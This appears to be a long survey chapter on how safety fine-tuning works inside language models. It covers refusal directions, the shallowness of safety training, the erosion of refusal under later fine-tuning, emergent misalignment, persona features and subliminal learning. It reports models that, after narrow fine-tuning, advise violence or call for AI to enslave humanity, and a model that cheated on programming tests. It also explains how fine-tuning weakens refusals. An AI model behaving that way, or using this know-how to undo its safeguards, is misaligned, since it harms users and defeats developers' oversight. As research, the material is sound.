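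Refusing a request also differs from recognising that it is harmful. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, reports that Zhao and colleagues (2025) found one direction for harmfulness at the end of the user's instruction and another for refusal at a later token, just before the answer. Some inputs suppressed the refusal even though the model still represented the request as harmful.

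This distinction matters for whether base models already contain a mechanism for refusal. Labunets compared published checkpoints of the one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. The base model refused almost none of 60 harmful prompts, and the direction computed from its activations had almost no effect on refusal. After supervised fine-tuning, the model refused nearly all of them and had a working refusal direction. That direction barely changed in the later stages of training, although refusal depended on it more strongly after DPO. Du and colleagues also found that refusal directions differ between base and post-trained models.

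These results suggest that post-training adds refusal, or at least gives it a new representation. However, Labunets points out that this way of estimating the direction could miss an earlier mechanism. A base model might also represent harmfulness without connecting it to refusal. Safety training would then only need to connect the two, which is the kind of change the weight updates in the artificial language seemed to make.

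### Why safety training concentrates on the opening of an answer

Qi and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mainly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens of an answer, according to Yang and colleagues' summary.

A base model can already continue an apology into a convincing refusal, so safety training may need to change little beyond the opening of the response. Suppose the base model begins its answer to a harmful request with an apology 5% of the time and continues to a full refusal in 95% of those cases, so it refuses about 5% of the time overall. If training raises the probability of the apology to 99% and changes nothing else, the model refuses about 94% of the time.

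The KL divergence between two models' answers is a sum with one term for each position:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

In the example, the first term is 2.9 and all the others are zero. A penalty on this divergence also does not push the model to change later tokens once the opening has determined the outcome.

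Researchers often call safety training shallow, referring to where it acts in the text rather than how deep it acts in the network. The model has to process the whole request through every layer before it can choose the first token of its response. In OLMo 2, the directions that best controlled refusal came from layers 7 to 10 of 16.

Safety that depends on a few tokens should be easier to disturb, since later training only has to change what the model does at those positions. Labunets notes that Qi and colleagues made safety more robust to later fine-tuning by spreading the changes from safety training more evenly over the answer.

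### Why refusal has so few dimensions

In August 2026, Labunets proposed that the same concentration on opening words explains why refusal occupies so few dimensions. Refusals in training data tend to start alike, often with "I'm sorry". For an answer that begins with token $r$, the gradient of the loss on that token with respect to the last layer's activation is

$$g = -w_r + \sum_k p_k w_k$$

where $w_k$ is the vector that the output layer uses to score token $k$, and $p_k$ is the probability the model gave that token. Gradient descent moves the activation against $g$, towards $w_r$. If every refusal starts with the same token, the term $-w_r$ is identical for all the prompts, from weapons to fraud. Unless the other term outweighs it, the gradients all point in roughly the same direction.

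To measure this, Labunets uses the stable rank of a matrix with one row per example, which is the sum of its squared singular values divided by the largest of them:

$$\mathrm{sr}(M) = \frac{\lVert M\rVert_F^2}{\lVert M\rVert_2^2}$$

The stable rank of a matrix equals 1 if all the rows lie along one line. A matrix with the rows $(3, 1)$ and $(3, -1)$ has an ordinary rank of 2, since the rows are not parallel. Its squared singular values are 18 and 2, so its stable rank, which is their sum divided by the larger one, is only $20/18$, or about 1.1. Refusal can similarly span several dimensions while nearly all of its strength lies in one.

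For the opening words, the calculation is exact. Take a matrix with a row for each training example and a column for each token, with a 1 marking the token that opens the refusal and zeros elsewhere. Its squared singular values are simply the number of times each opening occurs. With $N$ examples, they add up to $N$, so

$$\mathrm{sr} = \frac{N}{\text{count of the most common opening}} = \frac{1}{\text{largest opening-word frequency}}$$

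| Openings in the training refusals | Largest frequency | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|
| One shared by all | 1 | 1 |
| Four, equally common | 0.25 | 4 |
| Four, split 70/10/10/10 | 0.7 | about 1.4 |

The last two datasets each contain four openings, but the uneven one is much closer to having a single opening. Only the most common opening matters, so dividing the remaining 30% among more phrases would not change the result.

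The formula describes the training targets, but the activations may not follow it, because the gradient also depends on the model's predictions and the network transforms it on the way to earlier layers and to the weights. Labunets therefore measured the activations directly. Across the datasets, the differences between harmful prompts and the harmless average had stable ranks of about 1 to 3, and so did the activation changes from single training steps on refusals. The main direction of those changes had an average cosine similarity of 0.56 with the refusal direction, compared with about 0.02 for random vectors of the same length. The match was weaker for the other directions. In the middle of the network, the overlap between the two sets of directions depended more on the dataset than on whether the training answer was a refusal.

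The best evidence comes from an experiment in which Labunets trained copies of a model to refuse 40 chemistry questions that it had not refused before. The refusals in each run had 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different openings, used equally often. Training stopped at the first checkpoint that refused at least 60% of the questions. With more openings, the activations had a higher stable rank and refusal depended less on a single direction. Every run used the same questions, so their topics cannot explain the difference.

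Jain and colleagues' results with an artificial language fit this account. Every refusal in that language was the same null token, and after safety training the activations for unsafe inputs had one dominant direction. The largest singular value of the covariance matrix of these activations made up 62% of the total, compared with 12% for safe inputs.

The analysis used only one model with a billion weights, small sets of prompts and English text. The derivation covers only the first token in supervised fine-tuning, so it does not explain why refusal depended more on one direction after DPO. Collecting more varied refusals may have less effect than the formula implies, because the model's own refusals began in much less varied ways than the dataset's answers to the same prompts.

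### How later fine-tuning weakens refusal

Many developers fine-tune a released model again for their own purposes, and even harmless data can weaken its refusals. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used LoRA to train chat versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on three tasks in turn: completing code, summarising German news and answering science questions. They tried all six task orders and, after all three tasks in each, measured the share of 240 harmful requests that the model complied with. On average, this share rose from 52.1% to 68.7% for Mistral and from 5.8% to 33.5% for Llama.

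The order made a large difference. When the science questions came first, Llama's share rose to only 10.4% after that stage, but when they came last, it averaged 47.7% at the end. How much damage a dataset does can therefore depend on what the model has learned before. Training on code alone also weakened refusal, so a mixture of tasks is not necessary for this effect.

The researchers then tested replay, which mixes examples of the desired behaviour into the new training data. They used 500 examples, made up of 350 harmful requests and 150 harmless ones that look suspicious. In supervised replay, the model learns to imitate prepared refusals and helpful answers, while in distillation it learns to reproduce the original chat model's token scores on the same examples. The table shows averages over three task orders. The third column gives the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests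 that the model refused, and the last gives the cosine similarity between its refusal direction and the original one.

| Model and training | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused | Similarity to original direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, original | 52.1% | 13.0% | 1 |
| Tasks only | 69.6% | 3.9% | 0.74 |
| With supervised replay | 1.0% | 66.4% | 0.72 |
| With distillation | 46.7% | 18.1% | 0.98 |
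| With both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 0.96 |
| Llama, original | 5.8% | 72.4% | 1 |
| Tasks only | 38.3% | 11.1% | 0.89 |
| With supervised replay | 1.2% | 77.2% | 0.83 |
| With distillation | 4.9% | 74.9% | 1.00 |
| With both | 1.4% | 72.3% | 0.99 |

Training on the tasks alone made both models refuse fewer requests of all kinds, including harmless ones. They seem to have become more compliant in general, but they still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. The distance between the average activations for the two kinds of prompt shrank by only 28% in Mistral and 12% in Llama. Thousands of examples that go straight to the answer may make any other opening less likely. We would expect this from the concentration on first tokens, but the study does not test it.

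How far training rotated the refusal direction was a poor guide to safety. In Mistral, training on the tasks alone and training with supervised replay rotated it by about the same amount, but the model trained on the tasks alone answered 69.6% of the harmful requests, while the model trained with replay answered 1.0%. Distillation barely changed the direction, and the model still answered about half of the harmful requests, as Mistral had before this training.

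Refusal can also stop depending on the direction. In the original Llama model, 69% of refusals depended on it, compared with 71% after distillation and 6% after supervised replay. Replay may have taught the model other ways to refuse, which would fit the evidence for cones. Alternatively, the model may now refuse so decisively that losing part of the signal doesn't stop it. The search covered only one fixed layer and token position, so the direction may also have moved elsewhere.

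Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, follow the whole cone instead of a single direction. If the columns of $B_0$ are $k$ perpendicular unit vectors that span the original cone, and those of $B_t$ span the cone found after some fine-tuning, they measure drift as

$$\mathrm{Drift} = 1 - \frac{1}{k}\lVert B_0^\top B_t\rVert_*$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ is the sum of the singular values. For a single direction, this is 1 minus the size of the cosine similarity, so the rotation in Mistral after supervised replay would count as a drift of 0.28.

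They fine-tuned a chat version of Llama-3.1-8B and tracked three changes. Harmful prompts activated the original cone less and less, the cone itself drifted, and a growing share of the predicted movement fell inside it. Compliance rose alongside all three changes. However, the fine-tuning data consisted of harmful examples, so the experiment does not show that harmless training weakens refusal in the same way. The predicted movement is also rough, because it uses the gradient with respect to the activation and leaves out the Jacobians, which determine how a step on one prompt moves the activations of another in the update formula.

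To limit the damage, Asif and Amiri add a penalty for movement inside the original cone, with $P = B_0B_0^\top$ as the projection onto the space it spans and $\tilde h$ as the activation after the new training's adjustment:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{geom}} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert P(\tilde h - h)\rVert^2$$

The model can still learn the new task through all the other directions. Models trained this way reportedly resisted attacks about as well as the original chat models and performed competitively on the new tasks.

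This result and the finding that keeping the refusal direction is no reliable sign of safety mostly concern models with different starting points, so they conflict less than they seem to. Preserving the representation tends to preserve the model's original behaviour, which is what a developer wants if the model already refused well. Llama, when trained by distillation, kept both its refusal direction and its low rate of harmful answers. But in a model such as Mistral, which initially complied with half of the harmful requests, the representation has to change before the model can become safer.

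## Narrow training that changes behaviour broadly

Later fine-tuning can make a model comply with harmful requests, and it can also cause harmful behaviour that no one requested. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, a chat model from OpenAI, only to write insecure code, and it began to give harmful answers to ordinary questions unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment. Because the result was unexpected, it is a useful test for explanations of what fine-tuning changes inside a model. Such an explanation should also imply how far the change will spread.

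### The insecure-code experiment

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes the training data as 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer containing a security flaw that the request had not asked for. *Nature* published a later version of the study in January 2026. Nature Asia's Japanese press summary, *人工知能:整合性のとれていない大規模言語モデルはタスク間で悪影響を広げる可能性がある*, reports that the original GPT-4o rarely wrote insecure code, while the fine-tuned version did so over 80% of the time. On unrelated questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original. Some answers called for AI to enslave humanity, and others gave violent advice.

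Most later studies measure the effect similarly. A second model rates each answer's alignment and coherence from 0 to 100, and researchers count an answer as misaligned if it is coherent but scores below 30 for alignment. The standard test has only eight questions, and Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues warn in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) that the measured rates of misalignment depend on the questions, the judge and the thresholds.

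*Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) describes two controls from the original study. One used secure code, and the other used insecure code requested for a harmless educational purpose. Neither produced the effect, so learning to write insecure code is not enough to cause it. The stated purpose matters, perhaps because it changes what the answer implies about whoever wrote it. Someone who writes insecure code for a security class is being helpful, unlike someone who slips it into a stranger's program. A related reason may be that training lowers the loss by making the insecure answer more likely. If the request explains why the code should be insecure, following the request, which the model already knows how to do, makes that answer more likely. Without that explanation, training has to make the answer likely in some other way.

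Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that the effect does not depend on code. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on either correct or incorrect answers. Training on incorrect answers from any one of the fields caused broad misalignment, while training on correct answers did not. For example, a model trained on bad advice about cars suggested that someone who needed money rob a bank.

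They also tested whether fine-tuning simply removes safety training, as the wrapper hypothesis might suggest, by repeating the experiment on a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests. This version had a few narrow problems beforehand but no general misalignment, and fine-tuning on bad advice made it about as misaligned as the ordinary version. The loss of safety training therefore cannot fully explain the misalignment.

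### Persona features

Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns many characters from its pre-training text, some of them malicious, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the malicious ones. This lowers the training loss because malicious characters would give bad advice. But they also behave badly in other situations, so the misalignment spreads.

To look for such characters, they trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations for pre-training text. They then selected the 1,000 features whose activity on the test questions rose most after fine-tuning, and steered the original model with each. The ten that caused the most misalignment included one they call the toxic persona feature, which responds to quotations from morally questionable characters and to jailbreaks that ask the model to play a role. Several of the others respond to sarcasm.

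The researchers chose these features because they could cause misalignment, so that effect is less informative than the finding that subtracting them reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The toxic persona feature also separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one. A different kind of evidence came from reasoning models, which sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning after reinforcement learning that rewarded bad answers.

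The method is less suited to showing that fine-tuning created nothing new, because a dictionary learned from pre-training text has to describe any change in terms of features that predate fine-tuning. The persona is also probably not a single thing, because steering with the toxic persona feature produced more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, while steering with one of the sarcasm features did produce factual errors.

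Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Steering with single features made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They searched a million web documents for the sources of these features and found many stories about villains and domination. Reddy and colleagues, summarising this work, add that text written by models or laid out as instructions and responses seems important for turning the features into misaligned behaviour. Stories about villains may therefore contribute to the features without being enough to make an assistant misaligned.

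Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, need no dictionary. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that researchers can extract one automatically from a description of a trait. For "evil", they take the difference between a model's average activations when it is prompted to be evil and when it is prompted to be kind, much as others computed the refusal direction. They can then use the vector to monitor or suppress the trait. Chen and colleagues reported that narrow fine-tuning shifts models along such vectors. This supports the persona account, but the researchers chose the trait in advance, whereas the autoencoder found its features without being told to look for a persona.

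### Shared directions and shared heads

If fine-tuning strengthens something the model learned in pre-training, different harmful datasets should change the model in similar ways. Soligo and colleagues tested this in 2025 with three sets of bad advice, on medicine, finance and extreme sports. They subtracted average activations to get a misalignment direction for each fine-tuned model, and the cosine similarities between these directions were mostly above 0.8. Removing one model's direction from another also reduced the second model's misalignment.

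In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (October 2026) asked whether the models also share components. They used LoRA to train three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a chat model with 3 billion weights, on the same three topics. For each copy, they computed a misalignment direction at layer 23. They then inserted the output of one attention head at a time from the fine-tuned copy into the original model and measured how far the activation at layer 23 turned towards that direction. Of the 368 heads they tested, three were among the five with the largest effect in all three copies.

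They then did the reverse. While each fine-tuned model wrote its answers, they replaced the outputs of its own top five heads with those of the original chat model. The table gives the share of misaligned answers and, for comparison, the average over ten random sets of heads from the same layers.

| Bad advice on | No change | Top five heads restored | Random heads restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
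| Finance | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The answers did not become less coherent, so the drop does not come from breaking the model. But the test used only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each. For the medical model, the advantage over random heads was 10.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7 to 20.2. The nine prompts were also unusually good at provoking misalignment. On a larger set of 168 prompts, the same models gave misaligned answers only 27–35% of the time.

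Haseeb and Tahir also moved the outputs of the three shared heads from one fine-tuned model to another. This recovered between 59% and 119% of the heads' original effect on which of two fixed answers the model preferred, so the heads seem to have a similar function in all three models. That function is less clear, because a head can pass on a change that fine-tuning made in an earlier layer. The three models also started from the same weights, and some heads in those weights may be influential regardless of the training data. Ranking the heads of a model trained on good advice would have helped to distinguish these possibilities.

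Another problem, which Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, is that the three advice datasets resemble one another, and the similarity between directions does not hold outside this group. In a 32-billion-weight OLMo model, the average cosine similarity was 0.77 between the directions from medical and financial advice, but −0.04 between those from medical advice and insecure code. Removing the medical direction from the medical model cut its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, whereas removing the insecure-code direction raised them to 15.3%. The shared direction may therefore represent something like giving harmful advice, and so may the three shared heads, which come from models trained on the same kind of data.

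### Why a broad change might be easier to learn

None of this explains why a model trained to give bad medical advice also changes in other ways. According to Soligo and colleagues (2026), as summarised by Reddy and colleagues, a model can learn to give only bad medical advice, but the broad solution is more stable, reaches a lower loss and has more influence on the model's predictions for pre-training text.

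A small example shows how this could happen. Suppose a model represents a question by two numbers, $x = (x_1, x_2)$. The first is large for any request for advice, and the second marks medical topics, so a medical question is $(3, 1)$ and a financial one is $(3, 0)$. The model's tendency to give harmful advice is $w \cdot x$, where $w$ starts at zero. Training on the medical question raises this tendency to 1 for that question.

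| Solution | Weights $w$ | Length of $w$ | Medical question | Financial question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Broad | (0.33, 0) | 0.33 | 1 | 1 |
| Found by gradient descent | (0.3, 0.1) | 0.32 | 1 | 0.9 |

The narrow solution fits the data equally well but requires a change in the weights three times as large. Gradient descent moves $w$ along the input, which is mostly the part that all requests for advice share. If the training data also included financial questions with good answers, only the narrow solution would fit. The example also implies that the spread depends on how the model represents the training questions. With a training input of $(1, 3)$, where the shared part is small, another question $(1, 0)$ would reach only 0.1.

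Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for a narrower solution by varying the learning-rate schedule while training a Qwen model on risky financial advice. If any schedule had produced one, some runs should have been much better aligned than others without having a higher training loss. On the larger question sets, the biggest such difference was only about 2 to 4 points out of 100. This is consistent with Soligo and colleagues' claim, but the search covered one model and one dataset, and all the schedules may have led to the same solution.

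### Misalignment as ordinary generalisation

Li and colleagues argue that emergent misalignment needs no special explanation, because it spreads to prompts that the model already represents much like the training data. They averaged the original chat model's activations on the training prompts to get a centre $\mu$, and measured the distance of each test prompt from it:

$$d(x) = 1 - \cos(h_x, \mu)$$

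Both quantities come from the model before it learns anything harmful. Li and colleagues then fine-tuned models and scored how evil their answers were to 822 prompts from real users. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, answers to closer prompts were more evil, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. For the original models, the correlation was only −0.07.

We would expect this from the first-order update formula, because a training step mainly affects inputs that the model processes similarly. But the figure of −0.73 makes the relationship look tighter than it is. Li and colleagues reported the result from the best layer for each model and averaged scores over groups of up to 20 prompts, which removes much of the variation between individual prompts. In the three advice datasets, closer prompts also tended to be more open-ended, so distance may partly measure how much room a prompt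 leaves for a harmful answer. They found no strong link of that kind for insecure code.

Changing the format of the training data provides more direct evidence. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as Python functions and insecure code as answers to requests for advice. The harmful content stayed the same, but the rate of misaligned answers fell by an average of 52.5%. The rate fell with both changes of format, so the drop cannot be explained by one format being more harmful than the other.

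They also reject the idea that fine-tuning gives a model a general evil persona. When they told a model to be evil in its prompt, or showed it eight evil answers, a prompt's distance from the training data no longer predicted how evil the answer was. This evidence is weaker than it appears, for two reasons. The average correlation of −0.08 for the evil prompt combines −0.66 in one model with +0.69 in another, so distance did matter in those models, but in opposite directions. Fine-tuning could also strengthen a persona feature most on prompts close to the training data, which would be consistent with both accounts.

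In June 2026, Zhang and colleagues also used activations from before the harmful fine-tuning to predict the fine-tuned model's alignment score on each test question. They projected each question's activations onto 150 random directions, squared the results, and fitted a linear model to the scores. On held-out questions, the linear model explained 20–50% of the variation in scores. The method worked with activations from either the chat model or the base model, so some of what determines a question's score exists before any post-training.

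They also found that, in two Qwen models, the more a test prompt had overlapped with the training prompts before fine-tuning, the more its activations moved in the same direction as theirs, at least at the last token of the prompt. Overlap with random directions predicted almost nothing. The relationship was much stronger halfway through the network than in the last layer.

### Subliminal learning

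In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, a model picks up a trait from training data that seems unrelated to it, whereas in emergent misalignment the harmful content is visible in the data. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) uses a typical version of their experiment. A prompt tells a chat model, the teacher, to love an animal such as the owl. In the standard design, the teacher then writes sequences of numbers, and researchers fine-tune a second copy of the model, the student, on those numbers without the prompt. The student then names the owl more often than before when asked for its favourite animal. The cat-loving model in the Activation Difference Lens study got its preference this way.

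The transfer of the trait does not seem to depend on what the numbers mean. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites findings that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the training text destroys the effect. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues found no transfer when the teacher and student came from different base models.

They explained the need for a shared starting point with a simpler experiment and a theorem. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) describes the experiment, in which two networks, a teacher and a student, start with identical weights and have some extra outputs with no assigned purpose. The teacher learns to recognise handwritten digits. The student then learns only to copy the teacher's extra outputs on artificial inputs, and never sees a digit, a label or the outputs that the teacher uses for digits. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates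 Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) reports a replication in which students still recognised 55% of digits on average, compared with about 10% for guessing.

The theorem covers the student's first training step. In words, a student that starts where the teacher started and tries to copy its outputs will move partly in the direction in which the teacher moved, whatever inputs it trains on. To see why, let $\Delta$ be the change in the teacher's weights and $J$ the rate at which the copied outputs change with the weights. For small changes, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by $J\Delta$. A gradient step that reduces this difference changes the student's weights by $\eta J^\top J \Delta$, and its dot product with the teacher's change is

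$$\Delta \cdot \eta J^\top J \Delta = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

This is zero only if the teacher's change does not affect the copied outputs. If the student starts from different weights, its own rates of change replace $J^\top$, and the dot product can be positive or negative.

*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) stresses that nothing guarantees the same for later steps, especially once the teacher has moved far from its starting point. In the replication with digits, 78% of the student's steps pointed in a direction that improved digit recognition. But their average cosine similarity with the best direction was only 0.0075, so each step helped very little and the result depended on many steps adding up.

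The theorem also does not directly cover the owl experiment, because there a prompt changes the teacher's behaviour and its weights are the same as the student's. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that the prompt adds a direction to the teacher's activations and that the student learns to add a similar one. The trait almost stopped spreading when the researchers removed this direction while the teacher wrote its data, but still spread when they dropped the prompt and added the direction straight to the teacher's activations. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) measured how closely 30 students matched the teacher's direction. Their activations had moved 26% of the way along it, with a cosine similarity of 0.63.

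Students can acquire skills as well as preferences. *Beyond Owls* trained a teacher to count letters with 97.6% accuracy and then had it answer unrelated instructions. Training on those answers raised a student's letter-counting accuracy from 27.3% to 44.1%. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student can also pick up traits related to the teacher's, such as a preference for a different colour.

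Models wrote most of the datasets that cause emergent misalignment, so some of the effect could be subliminal. Zhang and colleagues tested this with chemistry answers that people posted on a public forum. Training on the most downvoted answers caused broad misalignment, so the effect does not require data from a misaligned teacher. Training on the most upvoted answers caused less misalignment, but still some. Good answers in a narrow field may therefore also cause misalignment, which the persona account does not obviously explain.

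### Which accounts predict new cases

Li and colleagues' distance measure comes closest to a forecast, because it ranks prompts using only the original model and the training prompts. But it cannot be used to predict whether a dataset will cause misalignment. The secure and insecure code datasets contain closely matched requests, so the distances would be nearly the same for both, yet only the insecure code causes misalignment. The measure also failed when they paraphrased a prompt or added a few random tokens to it. A direction they fitted to the scores worked better, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.75, but fitting it requires answers from a model that is already misaligned. Zhang and colleagues' regression has the same limitation, because it predicts results on new questions for a model they have already tested, not the effect of a new dataset.

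Persona features have given early warnings of misalignment. Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect answers in different proportions, and the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the data was incorrect. The standard test showed no misalignment until the proportion reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks, which scored 0% for misalignment on the standard test but was more deceptive in other tests. The researchers had not used these cases to find the feature, so the results count as predictions. Because these predictions require a model that has already been fine-tuned, they can help developers catch a problem but not avoid the training run.

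If training only strengthened a character the model already had, as the persona account holds, the misalignment should be easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues trained the insecure-code model on correct health advice for 35 steps, and misaligned answers fell to 0.5%. This prediction is less distinctive, however, because any small change in the weights might be as easy to reverse. The repaired model also remained more likely to write insecure code than one repaired with secure code, so training can remove most of the broad misalignment while leaving some of the narrow skill.

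Researchers have mostly used the shared direction to describe models after training. Predictions based on it were right that interventions would transfer between advice datasets, but wrong for insecure code. Nobody has yet tested whether the three shared heads matter in a model trained on a different kind of data. The claim that broad solutions are easier to learn explains why misalignment spreads, but researchers can't use it to predict how much will spread in a new case without a way to compare the broad and narrow solutions before training.

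Reddy and colleagues tested a link between training data and harmful answers more directly, by comparing their gradients. If training on an example of insecure code makes harmful answers more likely, the example's gradient should point in a similar direction to the gradient of those answers. They compared random pairs of insecure and secure examples. In a misaligned Mistral model, the insecure example's gradient was more similar to that of the harmful answers in 86.5% of pairs. In a Qwen model the figure was only 60.4%, and chance would give 50%. They computed these gradients in models that were already misaligned, using the models' own harmful answers, so this test too describes misalignment that was already known.

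The theorem about subliminal learning makes the clearest prediction, that transfer depends on a shared starting point, and the experiments with different base models agree with it. The theorem predicts the direction of the first training step but not the size of the final effect.

None of these accounts explains why models differ so much. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets in the same way and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery. On a scale where 0 is no change and 1 is the worst possible result, the average effect ranged from 0.565 in Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 in Qwen3.8-27B, and it had no clear relation to model size. Part of Ministral's score may reflect damage to its general abilities. Fine-tuning on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to the eight standard questions when averaged over the models,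 but it did increase discrimination. Even when two models gave misaligned answers to those questions at the same rate, they often misbehaved in different ways. In 68% of such pairs, at least one behaviour differed by more than 0.20, which is hard to reconcile with a single direction or persona that is stronger in some models than in others.

For Qwen3.8-27B, Domingues and colleagues suggest a cause unrelated to personas. Only 16 of the model's 64 layers use ordinary attention, and the researchers' LoRA setup did not train the components that move information between tokens in the other 48. They have not tested this explanation by training those components.

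## Why developers still make models safe by fine-tuning

Developers still rely on training to make their models safe, even though nobody foresaw emergent misalignment and researchers still cannot tell from a new dataset alone how far the effects of training on it will spread. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with the model GPT-6 Astra, calls alignment the "primary lever" for preventing misaligned behaviour. Some alignment work concerns pre-training data, but much of it happens after pre-training.

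One practical reason is that developers have to fine-tune a base model anyway to turn it into an assistant, and adding safety examples takes little extra effort. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) followed the published recipe for OLMo 3. Safety examples made up about 7% of the 2.15 million conversations for supervised fine-tuning and about 10% of the 270,000 preference pairs for DPO.

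### The argument for fine-tuning

The argument for fine-tuning has four premises. Pre-training has already given the model the concepts that safety training needs. A small update can select among behaviours the model is already capable of. Developers can make such an update cheaply and repeat it when they find a fault. Rebuilding the base model is expensive.

There is good evidence that pre-training supplies many of the concepts that fine-tuning relies on. Base models encode whether simple statements are true, and GPT-2 medium had neurons that promoted toxic words before anyone trained it to avoid them. The evidence on refusal is weaker, because Labunets could not find a working refusal direction in the base version of OLMo 2. Pre-training also supplies harmful capabilities, and the toxicity experiments suggest that preference training leaves them in place. These findings therefore support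 using fine-tuning to change what a model does, but not relying on it to make the model incapable of harm.

There is also evidence that small updates can select among behaviours. In theory, reward training can make a rare answer the usual one just by reweighting the answers a model already gives, and DPO made GPT-2 medium much less toxic while hardly changing its weights. But developers can't fully control which behaviours they select. Training on insecure code also produced violent advice, and three harmless training tasks made Llama-3-8B comply with more harmful requests. The selected behaviours may not last either. Ji and colleagues (2025), cited by Tice and colleagues, found that language models resist further training and revert to tendencies they learned in pre-training.

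Fine-tuning a model of moderate size can take much less computation than pre-training it. Tice and colleagues trained base models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, which took about 20,000 hours on H100 chips, a common type of processor in AI data centres. Supervised fine-tuning used about 4 billion tokens, or 0.7% as many. If it used the same chip time per token, it took about 145 hours. The largest developers' fine-tuning runs are no longer always this small. In a September 2026 post, OpenAI described restarting a "large frontier RL run" that it had paused until new safety requirements were in place.

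Developers can also repeat fine-tuning, but they can only correct the faults they find. When Wang and colleagues repaired their insecure-code model by fine-tuning it on good health advice, it kept some of its tendency to write insecure code. A developer who tested only for broad misalignment would have missed this.

The two premises about cost are true, but they only show that fine-tuning is convenient, which explains why a company would try it first. They would be just as true if changing pre-training produced much safer models. To find out whether it does, researchers have to change the pre-training data or objective and compare the results.

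### Teaching preferences during pre-training

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, made this comparison early on. Ordinary pre-training teaches a model to imitate internet text, including falsehoods, insults, private information and faulty code. They tried five objectives that take human preferences into account, on three tasks, and the best was conditional training. In this method, a reward model scores the text, and the language model learns to predict each token given both the preceding text and a label $c$ based on the score:

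$$\text{minimise } -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}, c)$$

When the model is in use, the developer sets $c$ to the label for good text. Suppose 5% of the continuations of some prompt in the corpus are insulting. An ordinary base model that matches the corpus perfectly writes an insult 5% of the time. A conditional model trained on the same text with perfect labels can be set to produce only the other 95%, though it would still write insults if someone changed the label.

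Conditional training satisfied the preferences much better than ordinary pre-training followed by fine-tuning with feedback. Korbak and colleagues describe the latter approach as "learning and then unlearning undesirable behavior". Conditional training also matched ordinary pre-training on other tasks, both before and after the models were fine-tuned for those tasks. These results are direct evidence against treating fine-tuning as the better method just because it is cheaper. However, the experiments predate today's long post-training pipelines, so they do not show how much of the advantage would remain after such a pipeline.

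### Removing harmful text or rewriting it

Conditional training keeps unwanted text in the corpus and labels it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) instead filters text about dangerous subjects out of the pre-training data, and presents this as a way to give open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and fine-tune, safeguards that resist tampering. Tice and colleagues, who used one of the project's unfiltered models as their baseline, cite the paper as showing that rigorous filtering can leave a model deeply ignorant of chosen technical subjects.

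Filtering a subject out of the training data might protect a model for longer than training it to refuse, because an attacker may have to add more to undo the protection. If the model has the knowledge but refuses to share it, a little fine-tuning that makes it more compliant may be enough. If the model never learned the subject, the attacker has to supply the missing information. The first attack needs a short program, while the second may need a long one. The protection depends on how much the filter missed and how much the model can work out from related subjects. It also does not stop a user from putting the missing information in the prompt.

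Filtering is less suitable for behaviour such as deception, because a model that has never encountered it may not know what to avoid. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) therefore rewrites some harmful text. For example, it prompts a model to turn a passage into a conversation between a parent and a middle-school-aged child. The conversation has to keep the original ideas, but the parent rephrases anything harmful and explains why it is sensitive. Each statement also has to be safe on its own, which matters because a language model learns to continue from any point in a text.

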